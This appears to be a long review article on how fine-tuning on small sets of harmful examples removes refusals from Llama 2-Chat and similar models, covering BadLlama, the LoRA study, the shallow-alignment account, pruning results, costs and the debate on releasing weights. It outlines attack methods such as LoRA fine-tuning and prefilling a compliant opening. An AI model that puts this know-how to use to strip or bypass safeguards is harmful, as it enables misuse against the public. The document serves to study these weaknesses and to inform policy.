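Businesses fine-tune chat models all the time, and Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommends it. Qi and colleagues therefore also trained on popular datasets not designed to do harm. These were Alpaca, the Stanford team's 52,000 examples; Dolly, about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks; and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. All three weakened the refusals, but much less than harmful data did, as the table shows. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where refusals weakened most.

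The researchers had removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Their Alpaca runs therefore resemble Hartford's training on filtered data, except that they started from a chat model that already refused. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered datasets might have removed fewer refusals.

The training settings also made a large difference. With Meta's recommended settings, one pass through Alpaca took Llama 2-Chat to 16.1%, and further passes did not make it consistently worse. With larger and more frequent adjustments to the weights, the figure reached 46.4%. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data may have this effect because the model forgets earlier training as it learns something new, or because training it to be more helpful works directly against training it to decline.

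Later results suggest that the harm from fine-tuning on ordinary tasks depends on the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama 2-Chat 7B and a Google model of similar size, Gemma 1.1, on three such tasks. Llama's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, to 15.4% after database queries, and to only 3.3% after school mathematics problems. Gemma's rate started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.9%. Training on harmful examples raised both models' rates above 80%.

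### Why so few examples may be enough

A hundred examples largely undid Meta's far larger training effort. Those examples cannot have taught the model much about the subjects on which it then complied. Examples about fraud or gambling do not teach a model to write malware, and none of Yang and colleagues' examples were in Chinese. Henderson, Qi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning exposed behaviour the guardrails had covered up, rather than adding new behaviour. That fits the results on held-out categories and Hartford's view of the base model. It does not explain why the guardrails gave way so easily, and researchers have proposed several answers.

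#### Refusal as a style of conversation

One answer comes from a study five months earlier of how little data it takes to make a chat model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained the 65B LLaMA base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People who compared the resulting model's answers with GPT-4's rated them equal or better 43% of the time. The model also beat a same-size version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. The researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on raw text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

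If refusing is part of that style, a few examples of a different style might be enough to replace it. The obedient-persona experiment fits this explanation well, because its ten examples changed only how the assistant presented itself and opened its replies. The spread to new subjects and languages also fits, since a style applies to any subject.

However, LIMA is weak evidence on refusals. Its training set included 13 prompts with some harmful element, each with an answer that declined in whole or in part and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. A handful of examples therefore taught it to refuse only some of the time. Llama 2-Chat refused far more reliably after far more training, and the hypothesis does not explain why behaviour trained so heavily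 should be as easy to replace as newly learned behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also only taught a base model new behaviour and did not try to remove behaviour from a finished chat model.

Later researchers have narrowed the hypothesis. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), follow-up studies found that much of the difference between base and chat models is in a small set of stylistic words, but that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. This correction concerns capabilities more than refusals, so the explanation of refusals mostly holds.

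#### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a more specific account, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They found that Llama 2-Chat 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made each of its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with an apology usually continues with a refusal.

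A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. Safety training can bring the whole product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone, and leave the second as high as it was in the base model. The researchers looked for this pattern by measuring the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The untouched chat model also often carried on with a harmful answer that someone else had started. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

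The way developers train refusals may explain this pattern. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then change their minds mid-sentence, so the supervised training data contains no such recoveries. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice stopping one.

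The account also explains why fine-tuning works so fast. The training loss for an example answer is the sum of −log P over its tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token. Suppose the chat model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a typical later token a probability of 0.5. Their losses are then 6.9 and 0.7, and the first token has a much larger effect on the weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues found this imbalance when they measured the losses and gradients in a run on 100 harmful examples. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of its replies.

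So far this is a correlation, since the early tokens might change most without being the reason that the refusals disappear. The researchers therefore held the early tokens nearly still during training to see what would happen. They multiplied each token's pull on the weights by

w = 2σ(β(log p₀ − log p)),

where p₀ is the probability the released model gives the token, p is the probability the model gives it now, and σ is the same function as in Meta's reward-model loss. At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1, which is ordinary training. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the released model, w shrinks, and a large β makes it shrink quickly. If training makes a token 2.7 times as likely, for example, w falls to 0.24 at the β used for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.95 at the β used after the fifth.

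In this experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples took Llama 2-Chat to 88.9%, averaged over three runs, and Gemma to 81.6%. With the constraint, Llama reached only 4.6% and Gemma 1.9%. Both models could still learn useful tasks, although Llama improved somewhat less on school mathematics. This is good evidence that the hundred examples had worked mainly through the early tokens. As a safeguard, the constraint can help only a company that controls the training.

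The researchers also tried deepening the safety training, which should have solved the problem if shallowness was its only cause. They trained Llama 2-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The new model was much better at breaking off harmful answers. When given five tokens of one, it continued in only 2.8% of cases. It also lost less safety when later trained on ordinary data. Training on harmful examples still undid its safety, though less completely in several of the tests. The experiment does not show whether 256 examples on top of Meta's training were too few to make a lasting difference, or whether fine-tuning can reverse deep safety training almost as easily as shallow.

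Later papers mostly build on this account. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the shallowness to incomplete learning at later positions in the answer and agrees that fine-tuning quickly overrides the limited changes at the start. *ShallowDefend* (2026), citing the 2024 paper, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It also presents a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. Training affects that model's output throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, so the concentration in the first few words seems to result from how developers usually train refusals.

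#### Safety in a small part of the weights

A third explanation is that refusals depend on a small share of the model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how important each of Llama 2-Chat's weights was when the model declined harmful requests and when it followed ordinary instructions. They then picked out the weights that mattered for the first but not the second, about 3% of the total. When they set these weights to zero, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0 to over 90%, while its average score on six general tests stayed largely the same.

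In a 7B model, that share is roughly 200 million weights. The requests in this experiment came from AdvBench, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it lacked standard refusal phrases, so the 90% figure has the weaknesses of any phrase search. Even so, the result shows that refusals in Llama 2-Chat were largely separable from its other abilities. This may be why Yang and colleagues could remove them and leave the general scores almost unchanged. The researchers also looked for directions in the weight matrices instead of individual weights, and found that about 2.5% of the directions were critical for safety. Removing these directions is a low-rank change like those LoRA makes, which is consistent with LoRA's success in the 2023 study.

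Fine-tuning can remove refusals without damaging this small region. Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights while fine-tuning on harmful examples. The freeze protected the model only against small changes, and low-cost fine-tuning still removed the refusals. The researchers suggest that the training creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The prefix-tuning result from 2023 is consistent with this, since that method changed none of Llama 2-Chat's original weights and still raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 42.4%.

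## October 2023: Llama 2-Chat 13B and 70B for under $200

Gade, Lermen and Ladish published their work on Llama 2-Chat in the same month as the two academic groups. With Charlie Rogers-Smith, also of Palisade Research, they altered the 13B version and named the result BadLlama. In a second study, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA on all three sizes, including the 70B version, which Yang and colleagues had lacked the hardware to train. The researchers reported that each study cost less than $200. They trained on thousands of examples, so their results don't show how little training is enough to remove refusals. But on this small budget, the second study produced a version of Meta's largest chat model that almost never refused and did as well as the original on two standard tests.

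### BadLlama

*unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) reported the first results on 12 October and put the cost at about $160. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The BadLlama paper followed on 31 October, and Gade and colleagues revised it in March and May 2024.

The researchers first tested the model on AdvBench, the list of 520 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues also used. For comparison, they tested the original Llama 2-Chat 13B and WizardLM-Uncensored, the community model built on Llama 2 13B. They also measured how refusal rates changed when each model had two or three attempts at each instruction.

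| Attempts allowed | Llama 2-Chat 13B | WizardLM-Uncensored | BadLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.03% | 13.26% | 2.11% |
| 2 | 98.84% | 5.00% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 2.11% | 0% |

BadLlama refused 11 of the 520 instructions on the first attempt and none by the third. Llama 2-Chat's refusals hardly changed with repetition, so they were not due to chance. WizardLM-Uncensored, which was already free to download, answered most of the instructions it had first refused when asked again. On this test, a user willing to repeat a request would have found little difference between BadLlama and WizardLM-Uncensored.

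Gade and colleagues thought poorly of AdvBench and checked these answers only by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "not ethical", counting every answer without one as compliance. The list is also repetitive. It contains 24 slight variations on a request for bomb-making instructions, and Lermen and colleagues found another 19 instructions that mention insider trading and 17 that mention a government database. A model that declined only the bomb requests would have a refusal rate of 4.6%, more than twice BadLlama's. Small differences between models on AdvBench therefore mean little, although repetition cannot explain a fall from 99% to 2%. More seriously, the list has few requests about biological weapons and other large-scale harms, which were the researchers' main concern.

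### RefusalBench and its human raters

The team therefore built its own test, RefusalBench. They wrote sample requests in seven categories of misuse and had GPT-4 produce about ten variations on each, which gave 783 requests. Hate speech is the largest category, with 143. Harassment, illegal activity, misinformation, and a combined homicide and self-harm category have 110 each. Hacking has 100, as does a mixed category that includes many requests about biological and other weapons. Only seven of the 783 requests contain the word "bomb", but the whole test came from roughly 80 ideas, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

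Three contractors judged whether each answer from BadLlama, Llama 2-Chat and WizardLM-Uncensored was a refusal. They saw the answers in random order and did not know which model had produced them. Llama 2-Chat's refusals are easy to recognise, so this precaution mattered most for comparing the other two models. The contractors disagreed on 3% of the answers, and the researchers settled those cases.

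Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything on RefusalBench. WizardLM-Uncensored followed between 60% and 80% of the requests, depending on the category. BadLlama followed about 99.5% in most categories but only 90% of the requests for hate speech. If it followed about 99.5% in all six other categories, it refused about 2% of requests overall, about the same as on AdvBench. WizardLM-Uncensored followed noticeably fewer requests than its AdvBench score would suggest, which may be because the requests were different or because human readers caught refusals that a phrase search had missed.

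A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a slightly different, safer one, which Gade and colleagues call a deflection. To catch deflections, they asked one person to rate every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1), with refusals scoring 0. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful and was higher than WizardLM-Uncensored's in every category. A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request, and BadLlama ranked above WizardLM-Uncensored in every category except hate speech.

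These ratings are the most informative part of the study because they measure how helpful the answers were, not just whether the model tried to answer. The model followed nearly every request, but its average rating was well short of "very helpful", which a refusal rate alone would not show. The October post reported lower success rates, about 90% for BadLlama and 64% for WizardLM-Uncensored, probably because it counted only helpful answers. However, one person's ratings can't be used to measure agreement, and the paper does not describe any of the raters as specialists in weapons or computer security.

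BadLlama lost a little general ability. On eight common tests, it scored slightly below Llama 2-Chat on most and slightly above it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The October post put the losses at a few percentage points at most. It suggested that training for ordinary performance at the same time, or training BadLlama further on existing datasets, could avoid these losses, but it did not report any attempt at either.

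### Conflicting accounts of BadLlama's training

According to Gade and colleagues, BadLlama cost less than $200 "even without any Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning techniques", the family of methods that includes LoRA. That implies full-parameter fine-tuning, and the latest version of the paper, from 28 May 2024, still includes the sentence. Five weeks later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a follow-up from Palisade Research, described the same work as 8-bit QLoRA that took tens of hours, which cannot be true of a model trained without parameter-efficient techniques.

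The most likely explanation is that there were two 13B models. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish list five versions of "Bad Llama" in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Three of them (7B, 13B and 70B) are labeled "LoRA", and the other two (7B and 13B) are not. Volkov may have described the 13B model labeled "LoRA". The paper's account of its own model is probably more reliable, because its authors trained the model and kept the sentence when they revised the text.

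The difference affects how much hardware someone would need to repeat the work. Full-parameter training of a 13B model takes at least two 80 GB data-centre GPUs, while the same model stored at 8 bits takes up about 13 GB and fits easily on one. The difference matters less for whether fine-tuning removes the refusals, since Qi and colleagues removed them from the 7B model about equally well with LoRA and with full-parameter training.

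### The 70B model on one graphics card

Lermen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2-Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B on artificial examples of harmful instructions followed by compliant answers. They used one graphics card and reported spending less than $200 in total to rent it and generate the examples. According to the forum post, one engineer did most of the work. Because a LoRA adapter is a small file separate from the model, one person could train it and share it with everyone else who had Llama 2-Chat.

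The altered 70B model refused 5 of AdvBench's 520 instructions, just under 1%. The researchers also tested a trick that needs no training, which was to remove the system prompt and end each instruction with the opening words of a compliant answer. With this trick, the original Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35% to 55% of AdvBench, and the altered 7B and 70B models refused none of it. An attacker could therefore get answers to about half of these instructions without fine-tuning, which mainly made the answers more reliable to obtain. The trick's success also fits the later finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that Llama 2-Chat's refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply.

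In a small, preliminary test, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish also tried five automatically generated jailbreaks on two models. These jailbreaks are strings of odd text that an attacker adds to a request, and they often failed. Sometimes the model took the added text as part of the request and wrote about an imaginary team or produced an unrequested table. A company that hosts its model can also filter out such strings, whereas a fine-tuned model needs no special wording that a filter could detect.

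On RefusalBench, the original 70B model refused 744 of the 783 requests and the altered one refused 5, with no more than two refusals in any category. The forum post gives 618 for the original and 3 for the altered model. The researchers do not explain the change, and both write-ups list the same 11 phrases for detecting refusals. The higher count for the original is more believable, because human raters in the BadLlama study found that the original 13B model refused almost everything. The altered model refused far fewer requests by either count, but the baseline is uncertain because the two counts for the original differ by 126 refusals.

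Phrase matching is part of the difficulty. The list suits Llama 2-Chat's usual wording, and the researchers needed another list, with 23 phrases, when they tested a different company's model. The search can also mistake other answers for refusals. One of the phrases is "as an ai", so a simple text search would count an answer that recommended something "as an aid". The altered 70B model's answers on RefusalBench were the only ones that a person also read, so the figure of 5 is more reliable than the others.

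#### The copyright requests

The training examples covered the same kinds of misuse as the seven test categories, so high compliance on the test might partly reflect training on similar requests. Yang and colleagues had avoided this problem by leaving three categories out of their training data. Lermen and colleagues addressed it after fine-tuning by adding an eighth category, copyright infringement, with 103 requests of a kind absent from the training examples.

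The altered model refused 0.6% of requests when copyright was excluded and 1.9% of all 886 requests when it was included. That is 17 refusals in total, 12 of which must have come from the copyright category. The model therefore refused about 12% of the copyright requests and complied with the rest, even though none of its training examples dealt with copyright. Lermen and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the willingness to comply had spread beyond the training topics. The model was still noticeably less willing to comply with copyright requests than with those in the seven other categories.

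Copyright is a fairly weak test of whether compliance spreads to new subjects, however. Many of the requests only ask for information about copyrighted works, and the researchers describe the category as much less harmful than the others. They also give no refusal rate for the original model on these requests. If it declined only half of them, the fine-tuning changed much less than the final figure suggests. The shadow alignment study is stronger evidence because it also tested the original models on its held-out categories.

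#### General ability, and a second developer's model

The altered 70B model scored 0.63 on the exam-style MMLU, compared with 0.62 for the original, and 0.83 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.82. These gains are too small to suggest that the model had improved, but they make it unlikely that the training damaged its general knowledge. The two tests cover less than the eight used for BadLlama or the six used by Yang and colleagues, and neither requires the model to write at length.

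A later version of the paper adds Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. For Mixtral, the researchers compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits instead of 8. The fine-tuning again greatly reduced refusals, so the weakness was not limited to Meta's safety training. General ability fell very slightly, from 0.683 to 0.676 on MMLU and from 0.859 to 0.853 on HellaSwag.

### What the $200 figure leaves out

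Gade and colleagues compared their budget with the cost of Meta's pretraining, the original training on raw text. They valued computing time at $1.50 per GPU-hour, so $200 would buy about 133 GPU-hours. Meta used 368,640 GPU-hours to pretrain the 13B model, which would cost $552,960 at the same price, or about 2,800 times BadLlama's $200 limit. Pretraining the whole Llama 2 family took 3,311,616 GPU-hours, or almost $5 million.

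At this ratio, many more people can afford to alter a model than to create one. Someone with $200 could not have trained a 13B model from scratch, but because Meta published the weights, they could alter its model and keep nearly all the ability that the half a million dollars had paid for.

The figure of 2,800 does not measure the difference between the cost of creating the refusals and the cost of removing them, though that difference was certainly large. The fine-tuning undid Meta's safety training and left the pretraining in place. Much of the safety work that Touvron and colleagues describe was human labour, so its cost would not appear in a count of GPU-hours.

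The $200 also excludes the researchers' own time. They spent a summer on the project, including the failed attempt with Alpaca, and they already knew how to train language models. Someone repeating the work with a known method would need less time but still some skill. The BadLlama team may not have paid this amount, because the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supported the research with its computing cluster. The figure is still a reasonable estimate of what a stranger would pay to rent the same equipment.

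Running the finished model also costs money. According to the forum post, running the 70B version at 8 bits takes about as much graphics memory as training it did. Few people own a card with that much memory, so a typical user would have to keep renting one. The unaltered Llama 2-Chat costs the same to run, so safety training adds nothing to this expense.

In another respect $200 was too high, because it was a budget and not the minimum cost. Volkov says BadLlama was trained on about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs. Yang and colleagues' earlier shadow alignment study used 100 examples and reported one GPU-hour, which would cost $1.50 at Gade and colleagues' price.

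An attacker also had a much cheaper alternative to pretraining. WizardLM-Uncensored was free to download and followed most of the requests in RefusalBench. Spending $200 on fine-tuning produced a model that refused less often and gave more helpful answers than WizardLM-Uncensored. It did not give attackers a capability they had previously lacked, except perhaps at 70B, where the forum post lists no uncensored model of equal quality.

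### Compliance and correct answers

None of the tests checked whether the harmful answers would work. Volkov later acknowledged that measures of compliance record whether a model tries to answer, not how good the answer is. In one published example, the altered 70B model was asked for a newspaper article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks. The article it wrote counts as compliance, even though it reminded readers twice that smoking is a dangerous habit.

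BadLlama's helpfulness ratings are fairly good evidence of how well the model helps with fraud, harassment and misinformation. An ordinary reader can judge whether a scam email is convincing or a threat frightening, and such text doesn't have to be accurate to do harm. These uses are close to the ones that Gade and colleagues expected to be the most harmful. The ratings are poor evidence of how well the model helps with weapons and hacking, because instructions can look thorough to a layperson and still not work. The researchers wrote that Llama 2 could probably already cause harm at scale, but that nobody knew how much.

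Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish said that in their experience the larger altered models gave more relevant and better-reasoned answers than the smaller ones. In response to one far-fetched request, the 7B model gave a repetitive plan and the 70B model a more specific one. Their claim is plausible, since larger models usually do better, but they gave only this example and judged it themselves. If they are right, removing refusals matters more as models improve, even if the refusal rate is the same for every size.

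A later method from the research organisation FAR.AI addresses part of this gap. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as

capability = accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.6 and its compliance rises from 0.05 to 0.99. The product rises from 0.03 to about 0.59. With an accuracy of 0.3, the same change in compliance would take it only to about 0.30.

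The 2023 studies measured compliance thoroughly but did not measure accuracy on dangerous subjects. MMLU is a poor substitute because most of its 57 subjects are harmless. Even multiplying compliance by accuracy has limits as a measure, since a person can know the right answer to an exam question without being able to guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

BadLlama might also understate what a determined attacker could do with Llama 2. Gade and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing and did not try to make it good at any particular crime. They expected that fine-tuning it for deception or harassment could make it considerably better at those tasks, but did not test this.

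### What the researchers withheld

The team did not release the altered weights, the training data or the exact methods from either study, though they offered to share RefusalBench on request. To guard against direct misuse of their models, they kept the 70B model within the research group and took standard precautions against theft. To make it harder for others to repeat the work and misuse the result, they published only an outline of the method, because they believed that "knowing the basic concept, cost, and results is enough" to convince readers. They acknowledged that even the outline might inspire others to try.

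The team thought the risk of direct misuse was low, partly because other developers had already released uncensored versions of Llama 2 that answered most harmful requests. Those releases are a fair reason to worry less about a leak, and they also weaken any claim that removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat gave attackers new abilities. The team's argument was stronger for future models, which might not have a comparable uncensored version.

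Secrecy also made the results harder to check. Outsiders cannot confirm the $200 figure, determine whether BadLlama's training used LoRA, or check how closely the training examples match RefusalBench. They also cannot tell how much of the result came from the amount of data and how much from its quality, though Volkov describes the 70B study's roughly 5,000 examples as better than BadLlama's 18,000. Volkov reused both datasets at Palisade Research, so *Badllama 3* is not an independent check on them. Lermen and colleagues presented the LoRA study as a talk at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, but a talk is not enough for others to repeat the experiment.

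The other two groups disclosed more. Qi and colleagues published code for reproducing their results, and Yang and colleagues described in detail how they had built their data and trained their models. Other researchers could therefore check the central finding without Palisade's files. Would-be attackers could also follow the academic papers, which limited what Palisade achieved by keeping its files secret. Withholding the 70B model itself probably did more to prevent misuse, because anyone could have used it immediately.

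### The four results of October 2023

The table below compares the four studies. The percentages can't be used to rank them, because each group chose its own requests and definition of success. The stated costs also cover different things, from computing time alone to computing and data together. The data sizes for the last two studies come from Volkov. Volkov's name for the smaller dataset refers to the 2024 workshop version of the LoRA study.

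| Study | Llama 2-Chat model | Training | Examples | Stated cost | Measure | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 7B and 13B | Full-parameter | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | Violation rate, 200 requests in held-out categories | 7B: 0% → 98.5%; 13B: 0% → 99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | 7B | Full-parameter | 10 or 100 | None for Llama 2-Chat; under $0.20 for ten examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate judged by GPT-4, 330 requests | 10 examples: 0.3% → 50.0%; 100 examples: 0.3% → 80.0% |
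| Gade and colleagues | 13B | Full-parameter according to the paper; QLoRA according to Volkov | About 18,000 | Under $200 | Refusal rate, AdvBench (520 requests) | 99.03% → 2.11% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 70B (also 7B and 13B) | QLoRA | About 5,000 | Under $200, including data | Refusals, RefusalBench (783 requests) | 70B: 744 → 5 |

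## September 2023 to 2024: what the results meant for releasing weights

On 13 September 2023, a few weeks before the first of these papers appeared, US senators held a closed forum on AI with more than 20 technology executives and campaigners. One of the campaigners, Center for Humane Technology co-founder Tristan Harris, said that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post reported his reply, citing two people familiar with the meeting. Meta declined to comment.

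Attendees remembered the exchange differently. Some recalled Harris answering that Llama 2's guidance was more detailed than anything a search would turn up. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, Zuckerberg's reply made attendees laugh. In his prepared remarks, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he agreed that Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards. The Press Herald also quoted him defending open source as a way to "level the playing field".

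The Post did not report which size of Llama 2 Harris's team had used, how it had removed the refusals or whether a specialist had checked the instructions. The October papers soon supported his claim that the refusals could be removed cheaply, and put the cost lower than he had. They offered much less support for his claim about weapons instructions, because none of them tested whether answers about weapons were correct. Zuckerberg had disputed only that removing the refusals mattered, and much of the later debate about releasing weights has been about the same question.

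### From cheap removal to release decisions

Lermen and colleagues drew the policy conclusion most explicitly. They showed that, for under $200, someone with the weights can remove a chat model's refusals and keep its abilities. Refusals in a downloaded model therefore restrain only people who choose to leave them in place.

A developer cannot take back released weights. As *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes, the developer can ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop, but existing copies keep working and users can pass them on directly, as they did with the original LLaMA. A safeguard in published weights would therefore have to withstand every removal method that anyone invents later, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness when it is discovered.

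Lermen and colleagues also expected later open-weight models to be much more capable, and so more useful to someone planning serious harm. There is decent evidence for this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download and alter a model with today's leading abilities within about two years.

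In their paper, the researchers concluded from these premises that evaluating the risks of fine-tuning should be a core part of deciding whether to release weights. Writing online about the same work, they went much further and urged Meta to reconsider publishing powerful models at all.

The October results are almost enough to support the first conclusion, that a developer should test a fine-tuned version of its model before release as well as the version with refusals intact. Testing only the intact model measures behaviour that a stranger can cheaply change. The call to stop publishing weights also depends on judging that a model stripped of its refusals would do serious harm, and that this harm would outweigh the benefits of openness. Lermen and colleagues believed both about future models and acknowledged that public weights make some safety research possible, but they did not estimate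 the harm or the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues describe other benefits, including more competition and the ability to use a model without sending private data to its developer. Some researchers also need models without safety filters, for example to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

### Public base models

The October methods gave attackers in 2023 few options they did not already have, because Meta had also published the Llama 2 base models and hobbyists were already making uncensored assistants from them. Removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat instead produced somewhat more helpful answers.

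The objection that Meta had also released the base model gives developers even less reason to count on refusals as a safeguard. When the base model is public, the chat model's refusals stop only people who don't look for an alternative. The objection also depends on Meta's choice to release both models. If a developer published only a chat model, outsiders would have no version without refusals until somebody made one, so the October results would matter more for that developer than they did for Meta.

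### Fine-tuning through a provider

Another objection is that keeping weights private doesn't solve the problem, since Qi and colleagues also removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. Kapoor and colleagues cite this result in warning against the assumption that hosted models are inherently safer.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that limiting the distribution of weights closes off one route to removing refusals but leaves the underlying weakness, because fine-tuning removes refusals from any model people are allowed to fine-tune. He finds the same gap in the European Union's AI rules. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals takes so little computing power that it would fall below any such threshold,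 although it may be the most dangerous change a person can make.

The usual reply is that a provider keeps control after the fine-tuning. It can screen the training examples, test the altered model, watch how the customer uses it and close the account. Kapoor and colleagues say only that closed developers can do this "in theory", and Qi and colleagues had found that screening and testing can both miss an attack. But a provider that misses an attack can later block it for every customer at once. Meta cannot do this for a copy of Llama 2 on someone's own computer. Companies that rent out computers to run open-weight models might help, because specialised hosts know which models their customers are using, but they can't help when a user runs the model at home.

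Gomes mostly answers that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both are evidence that people get round rules about hardware and office software, but neither involves would-be attackers switching to an open-weight model because a hosted one was closed to them. The evidence for displacement is therefore thin in the case that matters most here. Gomes proposes building controls into chips to log training runs and limit unverified ones, though he acknowledges that the many chips already in use are an obstacle.

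### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg's reply to Harris was an informal version of an idea that Kapoor and colleagues define more carefully. The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the harm it adds, through deliberate misuse, beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had recommended thinking in these terms, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes. For one kind of harm, the idea amounts to a subtraction:

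marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it.

Suppose that 60 out of every 1,000 people who attempt some harmful project succeed with a search engine, and 63 succeed if they can also use a chat model whose refusals have been removed. The marginal risk is then 3 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, whether fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate from 99% to 1% or from 50% to 1%. The October refusal rates therefore can't show how dangerous a release is. Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. If 63 would also succeed with a jailbroken hosted model, the open model adds nothing relative to that model, though it still adds 3 successes relative to the search engine.

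Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the added risk from open models. An analyst should name the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of that harm happens without open models, and describe the existing defences. The analyst should then present evidence of the added risk, consider how easily defences could adapt to it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but doesn't by itself show that risk has increased.

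They also assessed two specific cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security holes, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use that model without any skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, and there had already been several incidents.

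A threatening letter or a scam email, like a fake image, can do harm without being accurate. Cheap removal of refusals could therefore add real risk in harassment and fraud even if it added almost none in weapons.

The paper's 25 authors include Joelle Pineau of Meta and staff of Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, all organisations with an interest in open models. Another author, Peter Henderson, had worked on self-destructing models and on the study by Qi and colleagues. The authors acknowledge that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

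Evidence of harm may also arrive only after a release that nobody can reverse, as Özcan and colleagues argue. They warn that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far should not count as proof of safety. The baseline for comparison changes too, because once a model is public it becomes part of "existing technology", and analysts will compare the next release with it. In the example above, ten releases that each added 3 successes per 1,000 attempts would raise the figure from 60 to 90, though each would have looked almost harmless on its own.

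### A hackathon with an uncensored Llama 2 70B

One of the six incomplete studies, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), tested the danger that Harris had described. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a bioterrorist trying to work out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose a virus that they thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

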